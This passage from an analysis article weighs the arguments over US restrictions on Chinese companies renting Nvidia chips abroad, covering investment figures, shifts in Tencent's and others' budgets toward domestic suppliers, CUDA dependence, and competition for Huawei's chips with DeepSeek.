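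These delays also support the critics' argument, because they show how much Chinese developers had come to rely on rented chips. Ending a lease affects only future work, since a company keeps the models it has already trained, and governments cannot recall models that have been published for download.

The other main argument for allowing rentals is financial. American companies sell the chips, and by the end of September American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into China-linked companies that build, supply and run data centers in Southeast Asia, according to the New York Times analysis. If Chinese customers leave, part of their spending will go to Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Tencent is considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts.

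Nvidia's loss could be smaller than these budgets suggest because other customers want the chips. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that Asian data centers are already looking for American customers. But the falling rental prices show that the data centers have not replaced their Chinese customers at the old rates. Chinese chipmakers may also gain less than their customers want to spend, since AsiaOne's sources said domestic production couldn't keep up with demand.

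Jensen Huang's concern about software gives supporters of rentals a stronger long-term argument, since engineers who rent Nvidia chips keep writing programs for CUDA. If they switch to CANN, the US will have less leverage the next time it threatens to cut them off. Critics can accept this and still prefer to slow Chinese developers now, while Huawei's supply is short. The choice depends on whether delaying Chinese models by a year or two is worth more than keeping those developers dependent on American chips.

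The rule may affect DeepSeek mainly by increasing competition for Huawei's chips. If Tencent moved 15 billion yuan, half of its planned Nvidia spending, to the 950DT, it could order 60,000 chips at the reported price of 250,000 yuan each, more than a third of DeepSeek's order. Tencent will probably spend much of the money elsewhere, including at Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. But the November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC's factories. If Huawei's Chinese competitors can't deliver, more of their customers will have to wait for Huawei's chips, as DeepSeek is doing.
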